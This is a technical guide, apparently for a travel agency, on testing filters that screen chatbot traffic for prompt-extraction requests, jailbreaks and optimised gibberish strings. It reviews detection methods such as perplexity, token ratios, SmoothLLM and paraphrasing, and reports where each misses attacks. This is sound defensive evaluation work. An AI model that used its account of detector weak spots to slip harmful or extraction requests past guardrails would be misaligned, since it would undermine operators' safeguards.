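When an attack combines a readable request with an unreadable string, the agency should test the request alone, the string alone and the two together, because a detector may catch the request alone but miss it when the string is added. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for attacks in the target model's internal values, using 850 harmful requests with and without an optimised string at the end. When the target model was Llama 2, one detector, MTK, caught 93.5% of the prompts without the string but only 11.2% with it. When the target model was Mistral, MTK caught over 99% of both.

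### Keeping whole families out of tuning

To learn how the filter handles a new kind of attack, the agency has to keep some families of attacks out of tuning altogether. A family is a group of attacks with a common origin, such as one template or one program. Tuning includes training the classifier, setting its threshold and choosing between versions. If the agency divides its attacks at random, each family ends up in both the tuning set and the test set, which inflates the score, as Fomin found with whole datasets.

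Mosscap, one of Fomin's datasets, comes close to system-prompt extraction because it consists of attempts to get a protected password out of a chatbot. A classifier caught 99.5% of Mosscap prompts when its training data included others from the same collection, and 79.4% when it did not. The two tests used different samples of Mosscap, but both samples were large, so chance can't explain the 20-point gap.

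Near-copies can also turn up in datasets that look unrelated. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe a check for this, which they used when testing their own detector on 16 public datasets. They break each prompt into overlapping sequences of five characters and compare two prompts like this:

similarity = sequences found in both prompts / sequences found in either prompt

Prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into one group, and the whole group goes into either the training set or the test set. The similarity check finds prompts that differ by a few words but misses paraphrases and translations. Goehausen and Sousa use it only as a diagnostic and report their main scores on a random split.

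The agency also needs to keep some sources of harmless messages out of tuning, to check that the guardrail doesn't just recognise the ones it was tuned on. Nayan and colleagues kept one family of extraction attacks at a time out of training, and report that their detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the unseen family without flagging any harmless prompts. But they split the harmless prompts 70/20/10 between training, validation and testing, so the detector had trained on prompts much like the harmless ones in the test. A detector that had only learned to recognise those harmless collections, and flagged everything else, would also get a near-perfect score. It would then block many real customers.

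### Harmless messages that resemble attacks

Ordinary holiday questions are easy for the filter to pass, so testing with them is a poor way to find out which customers it will wrongly block. The agency should also test harmless messages that share some feature with an attack. For example, a customer may paste an error message full of brackets, send only a booking reference, write in Basque, mistype half the words, or ask what rules the assistant follows.

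In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of an ordinary set of harmless prompts, then ran them on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the smaller version flagged 13%.

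An overall false positive rate can hide this problem. If 1% of the agency's customers ask about the assistant's rules and the filter blocks 19% of them, that adds only 0.19 percentage points to the overall rate. The agency should report results separately for each kind of look-alike. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses a test set built this way, with 65 attempts to extract a secret, 60 attempts to hijack the model's task, 75 ordinary harmless prompts and 50 difficult ones. The design is good, but with only 50 difficult prompts, a single false alarm gives a rate of 2%.

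The agency's own logs are the best source of harmless messages, though they may contain some attacks. Public test sets also contain attacks labelled as harmless. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the evaluators read eight randomly chosen false positives. One was an explicit request for software to take over a vehicle's controls, so the detector was right to flag it. Eight prompts are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they show why someone should read a sample of the filter's apparent mistakes before blaming it.

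### Fixing the false positive rate

Two filters are comparable only if they block the same share of harmless messages. To set a 1% false positive rate, the agency scores a large set of harmless messages and places the threshold so that 1% of the scores exceed it. With 200 messages, the threshold would depend on just two of them, so a few thousand would be better. The agency then checks the rate on a second set of harmless messages.

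Both sets should come from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat messages, depending on the target model. A simple perplexity filter, also set to 5%, flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. The table shows how MTK's results with Llama 2 changed when the researchers set the threshold on real users' messages instead. Recall is the average over 12 families of attack.

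| Threshold set on | Intended false positive rate | Rate on ToxicChat | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

All three rows describe the same detector and the same attacks. A seller could truthfully advertise 96.5% recall at a 5% false positive rate measured on Dolly, but a buyer who held the false positive rate to 1% on real traffic would get 12.5% recall.

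Biswas's thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, far below the usual default of 0.5. A detector misses an attack when the attack scores below the threshold, so every missed attack had to score below 0.028. Biswas stresses these near-zero scores and treats them as a sign of dangerous overconfidence, but most of that apparent confidence follows from where he put the threshold.

### How many alarms are real

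Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service gets a million requests a day and 0.1% of them are attacks, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 950 attacks a day and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
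| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or 8.7%. In general, if a is the share of requests that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = aR / (aR + (1 − a)F)

Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 48.7%. Because most flags are false alarms, the service should not suspend an account over a single flag.

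This is hard to notice in testing because a test set usually has a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Goehausen and Sousa report recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 1.0% for their detector, almost the same as in the example above. In their test, 99.6% of its alarms were real, because about 73% of the prompts were attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, the same rates would again mean that only 8.7% of alarms were real.

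F1 scores also rise with the proportion of attacks. On Goehausen and Sousa's test set, a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 score of 84.4%. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of attacks, so the agency should report them and work out the share of alarms that are real from its own traffic.

### Recall for each category

The agency reports recall separately for each category at a fixed false positive rate. Fomin's comparison of two Meta guard models shows how much detail would be lost by averaging across categories.

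| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard is much better than the other model at catching harmful requests and much worse at catching extraction attempts. Which model has the higher average therefore depends largely on the mix of attacks in the test. An operator that needs both kinds of protection could run the two models together, but the averages alone wouldn't show this.

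The agency should also report results for each family within a category, because a guardrail can catch one family and miss much of another. Prompt Guard 2 caught every extraction attempt in Fomin's collection, but only about 35% of LeakAgent's requests in the comparison by Nayan and colleagues. In the MTK results with Llama 2, at the 5% setting, average recall was 57.0%, but recall was 96.3% for jailbreaks that people had shared online and 3.4% for requests translated into Zulu.

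Recall on some families also changes sharply with the threshold. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless messages, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts in one family with optimised strings. When the threshold was loosened to flag 7.6% of harmless messages, it caught every prompt in that family. All 500 prompts contained the same request and differed mainly in the string, so they probably had nearly identical scores. The agency can check for such jumps by measuring recall at two or three nearby thresholds.

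### How many attacks a test needs

A perfect score on a small set is weaker evidence than it looks. Take a filter that catches 60 of 60 attacks, as the one by Ahmed and colleagues did with noise-like suffixes. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the filter misses fewer than about 4.9% of such attacks. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks tested. On a service with 1,000 such attacks a day, it could still mean 49 misses a day.

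| Attacks tested, all caught | Possible miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 11 | 23.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row comes from the benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues, who set aside about 11 of their 57 extraction prompts (20%) for testing. Even a guardrail that caught all 11 might miss almost a quarter of similar attacks.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent examples of those the filter will receive in use. Sixty small variations on one request are closer to one example than to sixty, because a filter that catches one will usually catch the rest. Testing ten prompts from each of 30 attack families is more informative than testing 300 from one, although ten prompts give only a rough estimate of recall for any single family.

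### Public prompts and new ones

Keeping attack families out of tuning works only if the tester knows what the filter was trained on. Operators who download a guard model rarely know this, and its training data may include the public attacks they plan to test with. They can avoid this problem by writing new prompts.

In November 2025, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, published *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which compares how ten publicly available guard models handle old and new prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of his prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or company business. Each model judged each prompt once, and a program sorted the replies into "refuse" and "allow".

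Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the model's training data may have included some of the public prompts. He acknowledges that he can't prove this, and that the new prompts may just differ in style.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that passes almost everything would therefore score worse on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. The recall figures below are estimates from the published accuracies. The figures for new prompts are ranges because the study does not report how each model did on the 10 harmless ones.

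| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's recall barely changed, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes mostly from the mixture. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall sharply.

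Some of the new "attacks" are also questionable. In one, a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family, and in another, a user asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A model trained to detect harmful content could reasonably allow both. These prompts come from the social engineering and borderline categories, which have ten prompts each. Even if Qwen3Guard missed all 20, its recall on the remaining prompts would be at most 43%, so disputed labels can't explain the whole drop.

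An operator would do better to choose a guard model by its recall on new prompts at a fixed false positive rate than by the gap between its performance on public and new prompts, which Young concludes should be the main measure. A small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a filter that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the attacks in either set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

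Developers who have their training data can measure contamination directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports recall of 80.6% on S-Eval, a public set of attacks, and 78.4% after the developers removed a whole category that overlapped with their training data. The effect was small here, although removing the category also changed the mix of attacks. On another contaminated set, the model's recall was 99.9%, and the developers warn readers not to treat that figure as an independent estimate.

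Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its replies and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. When one prompt asked for a role-play about a shop's returns policy, Nemotron played the customer-service agent. The percentages are approximate because a program identified these cases by their long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

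The agency should record such replies as a third outcome, "no verdict". Otherwise the result depends on how its software handles them. Software that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let the request through. The wording of a guard model's instructions can also matter. Across the seven templates Young tried, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. The test should therefore use the same template, settings and software as the live service.

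The agency can't use the study's published error rates to decide which guard to buy, because they don't list extraction requests or gibberish separately. It can still copy the study's method by having someone who did not tune the filter write new extraction requests and new harmless questions about the assistant.

### Attackers who adapt

Results on a fixed test set understate how well attackers do, because a real attacker can see a refusal and try something else. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fomin says that leaving out whole datasets does not measure the risk from adaptive attacks either.

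A filter that catches 95% of malicious messages doesn't necessarily stop 95% of attackers, because even an unskilled attacker can try repeatedly. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one request will probably block a close variant.

The result also depends on which attacker the tester simulates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared several defences under two automated attack methods that try many candidate prompts.

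| Defence | Success of first attack method | Success of second attack method |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Prompt that encourages refusals | 75% | 7% |

A tester who used only the first method would keep the guard model and discard the prompt, while one who used only the second might do the opposite. The first method was no more successful against the guard model than the second, although it typically tried 720 candidates for each harmful behaviour and the second tried only 24.

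Nayan and colleagues placed their detector in front of several target models and tested it against two adaptive extraction programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, which revised their requests in response to the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, exact-match leakage was at most 0.01, and a looser measure based on matching passages was at most 0.09. These results are stronger evidence than recall on a fixed list, but both programs predate the detector, and an attack designed specifically for it might do better.

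The agency can run a smaller test of this kind on its own system, with a tester who sees only what a customer would see. It should decide the number of attempts in advance and record how many conversations end in a leak, including those where the filter flagged some messages. If the live service limits how many requests a user can send, the test should apply the same limit.

### What a test report can claim

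A test report should give enough detail for readers to judge the result, as in "Version 4 of the filter caught 285 of 300 extraction requests from 30 families that we kept out of tuning, at a threshold that flagged 1% of 5,000 real customer messages." This tells readers how many attacks were tested, how they differed from the tuning data and how often the filter raised false alarms. A claim such as "blocks 95% of extraction attacks" omits these details. The report should also give recall for each family and say which tests allowed the attacker to adapt.

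Goehausen and Sousa helpfully list what their results do not cover, including attackers who adapt to the detector, attacks that develop over several turns, and specialised language such as legal contracts. They also say that their deployed product was trained further on private data, so its results may differ from the published ones. A buyer should ask whether a reported score comes from the version on sale.

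No test of this kind can show that a guardrail "stops prompt extraction". If the agency never tested Basque, it can't claim that the guardrail will let Basque-speaking customers through or block extraction requests in Basque. If it tested only a fixed set of prompts, the result is an estimate for similar attacks, and the agency should not present it as evidence of protection against someone who studies the filter.

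Once the agency changes the filter to catch the held-out prompts it missed, those prompts become part of the tuning data. The agency can still use them to check whether a later version has gotten worse, but it needs a new set to measure how well the repaired filter catches unfamiliar attacks.

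## Screening prompts for gibberish

Safety classifiers score unreadable text unreliably, so many guardrails add a separate screen that checks whether a message looks like ordinary text, whatever its subject. Some screens only measure how unusual the text is. Others decode, alter or rewrite it before it reaches the classifier or the target model.

### Computing perplexity

The most common measure is perplexity. A language model, often a small one, goes through the prompt from left to right and computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. With n tokens and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

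perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If each probability is 0.0001, it is 10,000.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short unreadable string. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 0.0001. The negative base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are 1 and 4, so the average is (180 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 200 = 1.3. The perplexity is 10^1.3, or about 20, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 lets the prompt through.

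Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt and keeping the highest score. With windows of 10 tokens, at least one window falls entirely inside the strange string and scores 10,000. A window that is half ordinary text and half strange text scores only about 316, so windows much longer than the string have the original problem again.

One odd token can dominate the perplexity of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that a four-word sentence calling a film good has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, and that doubling the last letter of "good" raises it to 1,045. A short customer message with one typo can therefore score as high as an attack.

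### The first perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts produced with GCG and about 175,000 harmless ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All exceeded 200 except some that still had the optimiser's starting string of exclamation marks, and the researchers did not count those prompts as real attacks.

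Some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. They included single words, short phrases, code, mathematics, misspelt English and other languages. Many were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because it consists of a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG prompts in the test set. Its F2 score, which weights recall more than precision, was 99.1% on the test set without human-written attacks. That score implies fewer than 20 false alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts. But the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had the perplexity of normal text. It had also learned to classify short, strange messages as harmless, so it might pass a short optimised string sent without a request.

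Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and one that measures perplexity in windows of 10 tokens, using five open models. Both filters caught nearly every GCG prompt. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with a high of 16.2% on one model.

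The choice of threshold probably explains some of these false alarms. The threshold was the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Those requests are tidy English sentences, so their perplexity is low, and the filter flags any harmless instruction that scores higher than all of them.

The researchers also optimised the prompts for low perplexity. At one setting, almost all the resulting prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter, and they worked little better than sending the harmful request alone. Strings that were both fluent and effective were hard to find at the time.

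### Fluent strings

Perplexity can still detect strings from optimisers that ignore fluency. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used Llama 3.2 1B to compare the perplexity of 128 strings from a GCG-based method with that of real user messages from WildChat, and found that it separated the two almost perfectly. The strings were secret prompts that a developer can use to recognise copies of its model, but the optimiser had made them look unnatural in the same way as attack strings.

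Newer attack programs produce more fluent strings. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks from five programs, some of which aim for natural wording, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity alone ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt only 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. Matching the perplexities made this result almost inevitable. It shows how perplexity performs when fluency doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, but it doesn't estimate performance on a live service.

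Their own detector, CPD Online, looks for a small change that persists over many tokens. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before that token arrives. The detector first takes the median entropy across the operator's system prompt as a baseline. For each token in the user's message, it computes Z, the difference from that baseline divided by a measure of the usual spread. It then keeps a running total W that can't fall below zero:

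new W = max(0, old W + Z)

Suppose the alarm threshold is 8. A single surprising token with a Z of 3 raises the total to 3, and the ordinary tokens after it tend to bring it back to zero. Twenty tokens with a Z of 0.5 raise it to 10 and trigger the alarm, although none is striking alone. The last point where the total was zero is an estimate of where the suspicious string began.

CPD Online had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.85 on six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filter on each. Most of the improvement came from the running total. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of each token's improbability, the quantity that perplexity averages, had an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy.

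Despite these scores, CPD Online has a high false positive rate. On Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were chosen to be hard to classify, but an operator still could not block messages on this signal alone. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies that rent out models do not provide. An operator could run a small open model to get them, but this takes extra computation.

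Measuring how strange a prompt's text is doesn't help detect an attack written in ordinary prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. It flagged none of them at any of five thresholds on any of six models. They report this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records reuse the same 100 prompts. The result is still consistent with Alon and Kamfonas's finding three years earlier, when their classifier missed 23 human-written jailbreaks.

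### Counting characters per token

Encoded text is easier to recognise, and a filter can do it without running a language model. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has single tokens for strings that appeared often in the text it was built from. It usually gives common English words one token each but breaks encoded text into many short pieces.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character text into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the text still has 613 characters, but the tokenizer splits it into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags the enciphered text and passes the original because the threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, and lower ratios are flagged.

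The researchers, who work for the software company JFrog, applied five common encodings and ciphers to about 20,000 English prompts. The filter distinguished encoded prompts from plain ones with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding and cipher and all four tokenizers tested. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also scan a long message in small windows for an encoded part. Perplexity scores from three small models did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the plain ones. The filter adds almost no delay because the application has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

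Checking the number of characters per token is less reliable for Chinese and Arabic, where even ordinary text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest also checking the text with GPT-2's older tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese character into several tokens that mean nothing separately. The lengths of the decoded tokens then add up to more characters than the original text contained, which shows that the text is in such a script and not encoded English. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

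The study did not test optimised strings either. An optimiser can pick any token in the vocabulary, including long words, so its strings may have a normal number of characters per token. The study's harmless prompts were written instructions, but a travel agency's customers send booking references, web links and flight codes. Tokenizers split these into short pieces too, so the agency would have to set its own threshold.

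### Gibberish scanners

Open toolkits offer ready-made gibberish scanners. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used one from LLM Guard, which also has scanners for prompt injection, toxic language and confidential information. The gibberish scanner is a trained model that flags nonsensical input. It is easy to install, but like any classifier, it can become less accurate when inputs differ from its training data.

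In that study, the scanner received the system prompt, an example and the user's question as one text. A filter that averages over its input would be less sensitive to a short string in the question, just as perplexity over 200 tokens is. An operator who wants to judge the user's message should scan that message separately.

A scanner that marks the strange part of a prompt is more useful than one that only flags the whole prompt, because the guardrail can then remove or examine that part. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a scanner that does this using each token's probability and context.

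### Normalising and decoding

Normalising gives characters that look alike the same code. For example, the wide Latin letters used in some Japanese text become ordinary letters. Many filters also remove invisible characters and reduce repeated spaces to one. This takes very little time and lets the classifier recognise words it was trained on.

More aggressive normalising can damage legitimate text. Several Cyrillic letters look like Latin ones, and a filter that converts them all would garble a Russian message. Removing accents can change a customer's name, and some invisible characters are needed to display Persian correctly. The guardrail can avoid most of this damage by normalising only the copy sent to the classifier. But then the classifier and the target model receive different texts, so it's safer to score both versions and use the higher score, though this will block a few more harmless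 messages.

Decoding turns encoded text back into readable text. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, it raised the average score for encoded harmful prompts from 0.09 to 0.63. The whole preprocessing step added less than 0.1 milliseconds, while the small language model that turns the prompt into numbers took about 35 milliseconds.

The hard part is recognising what to decode. The paper's rule matches any four consecutive characters that could belong to the encoding, which includes most four-letter English words. A working filter needs a stricter rule, such as a minimum length and a check that the decoded text is readable. Counting characters per token can help find candidates for decoding.

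Some encoded text is harmless, such as an encoded image or access token that a developer pastes into a chat. Decoding it produces more unreadable text, so the filter can leave the original unchanged and pass the message to another screen. The filter should also limit how much it decodes, because a very large input could slow down the service.

### Breaking an optimised string

Some defences don't need to recognise an optimised string, because a small change usually stops it working. Cherepanova and Zou tested this by randomly removing, replacing or reordering tokens in strings they had optimised. They report in their summary that fewer than 20% still worked after losing one token, and fewer than 3% after losing their punctuation. In their detailed results, "over 70%" failed after one token was removed or replaced, so the share that still worked may be closer to 30%. Over 90% failed after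 changes to two or more tokens.

They counted a string as working only if the model still produced the exact target text, so some strings counted as failures may have produced similar text. They suggest removing punctuation as a simple defence. This takes almost no computation, but it would turn a price of 1.50 into 150 and break most computer code.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) reports the same fragility in GCG suffixes attached to harmful requests. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of the suffix, or replacing a continuous stretch of that length, reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence uses this in four steps:

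1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some characters in each.
2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A checker decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. The defence takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

The random changes fall anywhere in the prompt, so the defence doesn't have to find the suffix. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the defence as a wrapper that works with any language model.

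The vote makes a good result more reliable, provided that the changes usually break the attack. If a is the chance that one changed copy no longer works as an attack, and there are N copies, the chance that at least half of them fail is:

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The table gives the result for ten copies, assuming they fail independently.

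| Chance that one changed copy stops the attack | Chance that the vote stops it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

If an attack depends on a fragile string, voting across several changed copies raises an 80% chance of stopping it to near certainty. But fluent jailbreaks and most extraction requests are readable and survive spelling errors, so the vote is less likely to stop them than a single changed copy would be.

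The results of Pratap and colleagues are consistent with this. On average across six models, their fluent attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%, which they attribute to harm done by SmoothLLM's random changes. But the rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter never flagged anything. Something else must have caused that drop, such as random variation between answers, and it could also explain much of the rise with SmoothLLM. The study gives no sign that SmoothLLM helps against fluent attacks, and only weak evidence that it makes them more successful.

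SmoothLLM with ten copies also needs ten answers for every message, and its random character changes damage ordinary prompts. If it changes 10% of characters, a six-character booking reference survives in only about half the copies (0.9⁶ = 53%). An assistant that can make bookings must answer the copies with its tools switched off, or it might book the same hotel ten times.

### Deleting or rewriting the suspicious part

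Erase-and-Check, another defence in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and gives each shortened version to a safety filter. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If unfamiliar tokens have lowered a harmful text's score, as in the hand-worked classifier, deleting them restores the score. The method therefore provably catches an attack at least as often as the filter catches the bare request, as long as the added string is no longer than the maximum deletion.

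The guarantee doesn't help if the filter can't recognise the bare request or if there is no added string to delete. In the audit, the success rate of fluent attacks was 13.2% whether the method deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Checking the original prompt and 20 shortened versions takes 21 filter runs, each of which can raise a false alarm. If the runs were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, the method would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are similar.

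A second model can paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the gibberish string and keeps the request. Jain and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts before they reached three older models. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Target model | Request alone | With a GCG string | With the string, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
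| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request even without the string. The small improvement for Alpaca came from GPT-3.5 refusing to rewrite some requests.

Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%. Sometimes the paraphraser answered the instruction itself, and the target model then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also adds the delay of a full model response. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines paraphrasing with voting, using several rewritten copies to avoid the damage from random character changes. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, fluent attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time with this defence,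 so it did not help against them either.

A milder method splits words into smaller tokens than usual, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". In tests by Jain and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of GCG prompts on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But the success rate of harmful requests without a GCG string rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised requests. Tests of a defence that changes the prompt should therefore include attacks that the target model already refuses.

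### Block, clean or check again

Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping one in ten harmless prompts would be untenable and that applying other defences to flagged prompts would be better. Suppose the travel agency receives 50,000 harmless messages and its windowed filter flags 8.9% of them. Blocking every flagged message would turn away about 4,450 customers. If the agency instead sends the flagged messages to a guard model with a 0.8% false positive rate, it turns away about 36. The guard model's false positive rate could be higher on such unusual text, but it would have to be far higher for blocking to be the better choice.

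The delay is also modest. In tests by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, Llama Guard 2 took 0.51 seconds per prompt on a powerful graphics processor. Only customers whose messages were flagged would wait that long, so the average delay over all messages would be about 0.05 seconds.

The agency can choose a response for each kind of message.

| Message | What the screens find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random keystrokes | Short, with high perplexity | Ask the customer to retype it |
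| A booking reference alone | Short, with high perplexity, but in a known format | Pass |
| A question in Basque | High perplexity from a model trained mainly on English | Send to a check that handles Basque |
| An encoded request | Few characters per token, and readable once decoded | Score the decoded text |
| A readable request with a long unreadable string | One part far above the threshold | Score the request without the string; block it if unsafe, otherwise use the slower check |
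| A long unreadable string alone | High perplexity throughout, and no decoding works | Block |

Blocking suits the last case because few honest customers send such strings, and neither cleaning nor a guard model is likely to find any meaning in them. Cleaning works best when it recovers the exact text, as decoding does. If the cleaned text is a guess, the assistant should confirm the details with the customer before it books or refunds anything.

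A gibberish screen should only add an extra check to a message, never let it skip the normal one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online as a gate that called a guard model only for suspicious prompts. It avoided 42.2% of the calls to the first Llama Guard and 33.8% of those to Llama Guard 2, with about the same F1 scores as the guards alone. However, every attack in that test contained an optimised suffix. The researchers observe that malicious requests without a suffix have much the same entropy as normal ones, so a gate like this could let a plainly worded threat or extraction request reach the target model unchecked.

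## Training detectors for extraction requests and unfamiliar text

A gibberish screen passes any extraction request written in ordinary words, so the main classifier has to catch it. The travel agency can retrain that classifier on extraction requests and can also give it more input than a single message.

### What retraining adds

In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much retraining helps two prompt-injection detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. They trained both on extraction requests from the Raccoon benchmark and tested them on attacks from a different collection, LeakDojo. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

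| Detector | As released | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 33.3% | 85.4% |
| PIGuard | 66.7% | 87.2% |

The researchers' data included only 44 attack templates from Raccoon, so a few dozen varied templates may be enough for a large improvement. Each detector's best possible F1 score hardly changed, and PIGuard's fell slightly. The threshold that gives the best F1 score may flag far more harmless prompts than an operator would accept, so a detector can improve at the thresholds operators use without raising its best F1 score.

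Even a 5% false positive rate would block 2,500 of the agency's 50,000 harmless messages. The real rate could be higher, because the harmless prompts in the researchers' main tests were questions people typed into a search engine. Few of those resemble a question about a chatbot's instructions, so the agency needs to add its own harmless questions that do.

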